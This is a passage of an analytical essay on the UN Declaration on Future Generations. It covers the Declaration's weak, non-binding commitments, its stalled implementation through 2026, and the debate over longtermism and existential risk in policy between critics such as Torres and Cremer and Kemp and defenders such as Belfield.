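Governments that did use the word "existential" at the Summit and afterwards had particular dangers in mind. South Africa applied it to nuclear weapons, and Samoa, speaking for small island states, to climate change, which could make some of those countries uninhabitable. The word is natural for a country that may disappear, but it then describes the end of a nation rather than of humanity. The agreed phrase in the Pact can cover both meanings, which probably makes it easier to accept but less useful for setting priorities.

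### What the Declaration contains, and what it requires

The Declaration has ten guiding principles, thirteen commitments and nine actions. The principles cover peace, human rights, the opportunity for future generations to thrive, solidarity between generations, a healthy environment, responsible technology, gender equality, disability, racism and international cooperation. The commitments cover much of the same ground and add culture, Indigenous peoples, poverty, population change, migration, education and health. Most of these would benefit people alive now, and would benefit future generations mainly through those people.

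The actions are closer to what existential-risk researchers had asked for. Governments agree to use strategic foresight, to develop "stronger anticipatory risk analyses" and to invest in preparing for future global shocks, without putting an unfair share of the cost on the poorest. They also agree to coordinate policy on future generations across government departments. The UN would help countries with this if they asked. None of the actions has a deadline, a budget or a minimum standard, so a government could comply by running a single foresight exercise.

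The Pact and its annexes, including the Declaration, are not legally binding. Britain told the Assembly that the Declaration "is not a legal document" and cannot impose obligations or liability on anyone. It added that nothing in the text affects the rule against applying international law to past conduct. The United States said the Pact and its annexes create no new rights or obligations, and Iran called the documents voluntary. Assembly resolutions can sometimes help show, over many years, that states accept a rule as law, but statements like these make it harder to use the Declaration that way.

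The Declaration does create a political promise that parliaments, campaigners and other governments can quote back at those who made it. Its only definite instructions concern the UN itself. The Assembly must hold a high-level meeting on future generations during its 83rd session, which begins in September 2028, and the Secretary-General must write a report for that meeting.

Governments left two of the proposals in *Our Common Agenda* out of the Declaration entirely. One was the new role for the Trusteeship Council, along with the commission that Guterres had suggested in its place. The other was his plan for a global risk report every five years, though UN staff did not need governments' permission to write one.

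### From the Summit to the end of 2026

Guterres asked for $8.5 million to begin carrying out the Pact in 2025, and the Assembly gave him $2.9 million and seven new posts, according to IISD, a research institute that follows UN negotiations. The $2.9 million was less than 0.1 per cent of the UN's regular budget for the year. The request was mainly for purposes other than future generations. A United Nations press release lists 22 new posts for political affairs and peacebuilding and ten for digital technology.

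The Envoy's appointment seemed close in October 2024, when Guy Ryder, the UN's head of policy, told a conference in Hamburg that Guterres would make it "in the coming weeks", but Guterres did not. *Future Generations in Global Governance* (Tilbury, 2026), a review by a former commissioner for future generations in Gibraltar, reports that the Assembly's budget committee declined to pay for the post in June 2025. The post was also missing from the proposed budget for 2026. UN officials had finished a job description and budget by then, but the United Nations' *Paragraph 32(a)*, part of its online record of progress on the Pact, lists the appointment as "temporarily on hold" and gives the UN's finances and continuing reforms, including the cost-cutting programme UN80, as the reasons.

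A financial crisis is enough to explain why a senior post was not created, but the wording probably made refusal easier. Because the Assembly had only taken note of the proposal, it could refuse the money without breaking any agreement. If the "request" in the second revision had survived, Guterres would have had a stronger claim, but he might still not have got an Envoy. The Assembly gave him only about a third of what he wanted even for the parts of the Pact it had approved.

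In the meantime, the UN has chosen cheaper measures. The Secretary-General's office is setting up a network of "focal points", existing staff in each UN body who would encourage long-term thinking. The United Nations' *Paragraph 31* gives June 2026 as the deadline. Tilbury reported that the network planned to first meet in early 2026, but he still called it "incoming" that August. Jamaica and the Netherlands have also brought together a group of sympathetic governments to press for the Declaration. These arrangements may last, but a focal point with another job has far less influence than an Envoy who can speak to heads of government.

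By mid-2025 a UN task team had drawn up a short paper under Action 54 that listed existing crisis mechanisms, proposed definitions and outlined how to involve member states. Consultations with governments were due in the last three months of 2025, but in January 2026 the UN's progress page still listed them as upcoming.

The European Commission, the EU's executive, has given the fullest response so far. On 4 March 2026 it adopted a Strategy on Intergenerational Fairness, which it presented as a contribution to the Pact. The EU now has a commissioner responsible for intergenerational fairness. The Commission will check major proposals for their effects on young people, build an index of inequality between generations and publish a progress report in early 2028. Tilbury, who advises the Commission, contrasts its speed with the UN's delay.

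The contrast between the institutions is fair, but the two projects would benefit somewhat different people. Much of the EU strategy concerns housing, jobs, health care and inherited wealth. These matter a great deal to young Europeans, whom the Declaration does not count as future generations. The strategy's use of foresight and impact assessments could help people not yet born, but Tilbury's account of the strategy does not deal with extinction or global catastrophe.

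The president of the General Assembly held an informal meeting on 14 July 2026 to review progress on the Pact, and governments there reaffirmed their plan for the 2028 review. Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. His successor will take over with the post of Envoy still unfilled and will have to report to the 2028 meeting on what governments have done.

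## Objections to bringing existential risk into policy, and the replies

Most critics have targeted longtermism itself more than the texts that governments adopted. Anja Kaspersen and Wendell Wallach addressed the UN's own proposals more directly in a September 2022 essay for the Carnegie Council, an ethics institute in New York. They wrote that longtermism runs "like a red thread" through *Our Common Agenda*, and thought its influence there would be harmful.

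### The cost to people alive now

Kaspersen and Wallach argued that governments cannot spend the same money on preparing for future pandemics and on treating preventable diseases today. The gains from treatment are fairly certain, while those from guarding against remote dangers are speculative. To illustrate the difficulty, they imagined governments devoting a quarter of all human resources to stopping asteroids. That would be absurd, as would spending nothing, but there is no obvious way to find the right amount in between.

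*Longtermism and Its Limits* (2025), published on the American Philosophical Association's blog, makes a similar argument. It criticizes a version of strong longtermism that always puts future people's interests first because they vastly outnumber the living. Anyone who believed this would want much more spending on extinction risk, and the money "will have to come from somewhere".

Defenders of longtermism disagreed about how to answer critics. In the forum post *Carnegie Council misunderstands longtermism*, one defender protested that no effective altruist they knew of wanted to disregard contemporary issues. A sympathetic reader replied that the UN can spend its resources only once, and cited climate policy as a warning. When Bjørn Lomborg argued in the early 2000s for spending on poverty instead of climate, the economist Michael Grubb answered that no government planned to take the cost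 of climate policy out of its aid budget. According to the reader, much of the international money for cutting emissions now comes from those budgets. If so, a new priority can displace an old one even if nobody intends it.

A better answer is that the interests of present and future people overlap, most clearly in preventing nuclear war and pandemics. Many measures against a catastrophic pandemic, such as faster vaccine production, also help in ordinary outbreaks. The overlap is smallest for measures that matter only after nearly everyone has died, such as a shelter that might save the species but would protect only a few thousand people.

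The objection does not fit the Declaration on Future Generations. In its preamble, governments call investment in peace, sustainable development, human rights and the rule of law "the most effective way" to protect future generations. The zero draft had a similar sentence, to which governments added sustainable development and the rule of law during the talks. They also promise to eradicate extreme poverty, both to meet present needs and to give later generations a more prosperous start. This position is almost the reverse of strong longtermism. It is also very convenient, since a minister can present the existing aid budget as a policy for future generations. Governments offered no evidence that these investments are the most effective protection, and a richer, more peaceful world could still suffer an engineered pandemic.

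Lynch reported a different suspicion among some low- and middle-income countries, which saw the UN's initiative as a gimmick to rebrand existing programmes and a distraction from rich countries' failure to pay for climate action and development. This objection is harder to dismiss, because the UN has spent very little on future generations, but diplomats negotiated over the subject for more than two years.

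### Excusing present harm

Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian who was once a visiting scholar at CSER, argued in *The Dangerous Ideas of “Longtermism” and “Existential Risk”* (Current Affairs, 2021) that longtermism gives people a “moral excuse” to dismiss or minimise great atrocities.

The argument rests on arithmetic by the philosophers Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill. Suppose that 10¹⁴ people are still to be born, and that some action lowers the chance of extinction by one in a hundred million. On average, that saves a million future lives, so the action is worth as much as saving a million people now. With a large enough future population, the same tiny change outweighs any number of living people. By the same reasoning, a disaster that humanity survives matters far less than extinction, and Torres thinks this is why some longtermists seem relaxed about climate change. In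 a later essay, excerpted in The Living Library's *Against longtermism*, Torres warned that such thinking could make living people more likely to "suffer extreme harms, even death".

Torres quotes selectively. For example, Torres quotes Nick Bostrom, the Oxford philosopher who introduced the term existential risk, as calling its reduction "priority number one, two, three, and four". Torres omits the start of Bostrom's sentence, which limits the claim to standard utilitarians. But Bostrom also described the worst disasters in history as "mere ripples on the surface of the great sea of life", which even some defenders find hard to justify.

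Haydn Belfield, a researcher at CSER, had answered an earlier version of the case a few months before. Belfield (2021), in *Response to Torres The Case Against Longtermism*, conceded that many of the criticisms of Bostrom were fair, but argued that newer forms of longtermism do not depend on minuscule probabilities. Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe this century at one in six, and Belfield thought good policies might reduce that risk by 1 to 10 per cent. Even a 1 per cent reduction would lower the chance of catastrophe by one in 600. If the catastrophe would kill everyone, that would save about 13 million of the eight billion people now alive, in expectation, without counting future people.

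This is a good reply if Ord's estimate is roughly right. Cremer and Kemp (*Democratising Risk*, 2021) doubted that anyone could evaluate its accuracy, and warned that a precise number gives lay readers a false impression of scientific authority. If the risk were one in 6,000, the same reduction would be worth about 13,000 lives. That might still justify a cheap precaution, but reducing the risk would no longer dominate a government's budget.

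Torres also worries that longtermism could be used to justify violence. In *Treacherous Utopia*, an article in the Danish futures magazine Farsight, Torres cited the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has argued that states should be willing to strike data centres in countries that defy limits on AI, even at the risk of nuclear war. Anders Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, replied that he had never met a longtermist who condones violence, and that critics should look at what people actually propose. Belfield replied that every theory that judges actions by their results can be made to justify something horrible. That is true, but longtermism weighs the interests of far more people against a given harm than most such theories do, so the temptation to justify the harm is greater.

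The UN texts do well on Sandberg's test because governments did not rank future people above present ones or authorise force on their behalf. In the same article, Torres accepted that people can embrace long-term thinking without trying to maximise the future population. The charge therefore applies to a philosophy that governments did not adopt.

### Who gains from long-term language

Kaspersen and Wallach warned that long-term language could become "a Trojan horse for the vested interests of a select few". They asked readers to imagine a billionaire who has invested in a technology that does some harm now and might one day wipe out humanity. The billionaire fears that regulation of the present harms would reduce profits, and could try to avoid it by funding thinkers who worry about the distant dangers, so that the public believes somebody is dealing with the "big" threat. Kaspersen and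 Wallach thought this was already happening with AI. They wrote that institutes studying AI's existential risks get much of their money from billionaires who are also building AI, while research on harmful current uses struggles for funds.

They did not accuse Guterres of planning this ("We are not saying that this is the intention"), and they believed that philosophers like MacAskill meant well. They worried about what "harmless-sounding words" could later justify, especially as Guterres wanted his Futures Lab to help governments "enhance long-termism".

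The funding pattern is real, but it is weak evidence that long-term arguments lead regulators to neglect present harms. Donors may be frightened of what they are building, and Kaspersen and Wallach did not name a regulator that had neglected a present harm for this reason. They quoted MacAskill suggesting that the world might want to regulate some areas of AI or slow them down, which is not what one would expect from an ally of investors. The forum post replying to them went further and accepted slower AI production as a worthwhile tradeoff. Kaspersen and Wallach had already objected that it would be hard to decide which areas to slow, and that governments might neglect current uses in the meantime.

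The present harms that critics cite are serious. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, has published an argument that dangers to the Global South now and in the near future deserve more concern than a future superintelligence. Its main example is semi-autonomous weapons, used mostly by northern militaries against people in the South.

In the Declaration, governments pledge to reduce the risks of "existing, new and emerging technologies". The zero draft covered only new and emerging ones, so the final wording gives regulators less excuse to ignore present harms. Technology companies could still comfortably support the sentence, because it begins with harnessing the benefits and sets no rules. But that would be due to the text's vagueness rather than its focus on the future.

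### A moral theory behind the slogan

Kaspersen and Wallach also objected that longtermism is a form of utilitarianism, the theory that people should do whatever brings the most good overall. Opponents of utilitarianism have argued for centuries that some duties hold whatever the consequences, or that ethics is mainly about character. Kaspersen and Wallach accused longtermists of trying to make "an end run around" this debate with attractive slogans. Hardly anyone will speak against future generations, so a government might endorse a slogan about them without noticing the theory behind it.

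A commenter on the forum post thought this confused a conclusion with one of the arguments for it. Peter Singer, who wrote *Animal Liberation*, is a utilitarian, but his readers can object to cruelty on farms without becoming utilitarians. Belfield added that Ord also draws on conservatism, virtue ethics and obligations to past generations to argue for protecting humanity's future.

Cremer and Kemp accept part of this reply. They agree that many moral theories give reasons to prevent extinction, but deny that those theories support strong longtermism, in which the far future can outweigh almost everything else. In a survey they cite, fewer than a quarter of philosophers were consequentialists, a group that includes utilitarians. Their distinction seems right, so governments can accept the widely shared claim that there are moral reasons to prevent extinction without taking a position on strong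 longtermism.

In the Declaration on Future Generations, governments relied on human rights, international law and "leaving no one behind". They promised to protect the poorest from an unfair share of the costs of preparing for shocks, a promise that a strict utilitarian would break whenever doing so did more good overall. They replaced Guterres's "long-termism" with "long-term thinking". They also defined future generations as those who "will inherit this planet", which is hard to reconcile with the hope of settling other planets.

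UN officials noted that the Charter's concern for later generations is much older than longtermism, so longtermism isn't needed to explain why the UN cares about the future. Some of longtermism's critics care about the future too. *Climate crisis and the dangers of tech-obsessed long-termism*, an article in The Conversation, complains that longtermists have captured a useful term, and calls for "true long-term thinking" about climate breakdown.

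### Who may speak for people not yet born

Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp, who worked at the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, criticised their own field. They called its dominant approach "techno-utopian" because it combines strong longtermism and utilitarianism with transhumanism, which values using technology to go beyond present human nature. They pointed out that under Bostrom's definition, a billion years of fair and sustainable human life would count as an existential catastrophe if humanity never developed much more technology. They suspected that few people would put such a future in the same category as extinction.

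Cremer and Kemp thought it dangerous for a small group with unusual views to advise governments. Its members clustered in a few elite universities and the San Francisco Bay Area, and depended on very rich donors. By December 2021, the foundation Open Philanthropy had given $196 million for work on risks from AI and $99 million for biosecurity and pandemic preparedness. In *Democratising Risk*, a version republished in 2024, Cremer and Kemp added that the approach suits the interests of elites who are themselves contributing to existential risk.

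Some writers concerned with poorer countries object that a focus on existential risk may neglect the dangers those countries face. A contributor to the South African news site Daily Maverick warned that longtermists' preferences may have nothing to do with poverty, conflict or climate change, which are acute problems in Africa. The contributor cited a passage, which Greaves and MacAskill later deleted from their work, saying that people judging an action could often ignore its effects over the first hundred or even thousand years. In *Existential risk for whom?*, an abstract for a 2026 conference, Kolinjivadi attacks Bill Gates for saying that climate change is not an existential risk to humanity. Gates may be right if the term means extinction, but if governments reserve their greatest efforts for existential risks, the definition determines which people they protect.

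Belfield replied that someone should argue for future people because they have no voice or vote and cannot retaliate when the living pass burdens on to them. A co-director of CSER, commenting on Belfield's post, agreed with Torres on one point, that long-term plans should not come overwhelmingly from people of one background. The co-director wrote that such plans would miss important values and lack legitimacy.

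Future people cannot authorise either the researchers who claim to speak for them or the politicians who ignore them. Living people can decide who chooses a representative for future people and how much power that representative gets. Cremer and Kemp wanted citizens' assemblies to examine policies before governments adopt them, arguing that ordinary voters would be cautious about catastrophes because they might die in one. This argument applies well to a nuclear war next year, but less well to harm that begins after every member of the assembly has died.

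Guterres would have chosen the UN Envoy himself, so the Envoy might have been unrepresentative. But the Assembly recognised only an "advisory and advocacy role" for the UN, so the Envoy could have given bad advice but could not have imposed it. The objection is stronger against the earlier stages, when Guterres took advice from unnamed "thought leaders" and a British parliamentary group relied on a secretariat paid for by private donors. Nobody had elected these advisers, and the public had little chance to question them.

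Cremer and Kemp also feared that governments would use the threat of extinction to seize emergency powers and then keep them. They cited the American president's sole authority to launch nuclear weapons as an example of what such a threat can justify. Governments refused the much milder standing authority that Guterres wanted for the Emergency Platform and, whatever their reasons, showed the kind of restraint that Cremer and Kemp recommend. Cremer and Kemp also want researchers to study extinction separately from disputes about which futures are worth having, and the US Congress came close to this when it defined existential risk as human extinction alone.

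### Promises too general to reduce risk

Other critics complained that governments were doing too little about existential threats. In *Comments on the Zero Draft of the UN Declaration on Future Generations*, the youth charity Peace Child International judged the first draft by the method officials had used to prepare the 1992 Rio Earth Summit, which was to identify a problem, set objectives, agree on actions and calculate the costs. The charity found nothing on costs, and objectives that had "little, if anything, to do with the existential threats" facing future generations. It said the UN had already made most of the promises, on peace, poverty, education and health, and had failed to keep them. It also objected that the proposed progress reports would measure progress without producing it.

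These complaints apply equally to the adopted Declaration, except that governments agreed to a single report and review meeting, so they will measure progress only once.

Peace Child's alternative would have been even harder to carry out. The group wanted governments to abolish war, eliminate nuclear weapons and end the use of fossil fuels by 2045. It also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to lose their veto, which would require those members' agreement. Its cheaper ideas were more realistic, such as a university network costing a few million dollars to study which present actions endanger future generations.

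Cremer and Kemp's work suggests a partial defence of the general promises. They criticise existential-risk researchers for concentrating on hazards, such as a new virus, and neglecting what makes societies vulnerable to them. If they are right, good health systems, less inequality and fewer wars would reduce catastrophic risk even though none of them is aimed at preventing extinction. The Declaration promises all three. This defence works only if governments do more because of the Declaration than they would have done anyway, and Richard Gowan, a UN expert at the International Crisis Group, doubted early on that they would. He told Lynch in 2022 that the long-term view was fascinating at a diplomatic dinner party, but that diplomats did not base their work on it the next morning. A universal health system would save lives in a pandemic whatever a government's reason for building it, but governments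 had already promised one in 2015, in the Sustainable Development Goals.
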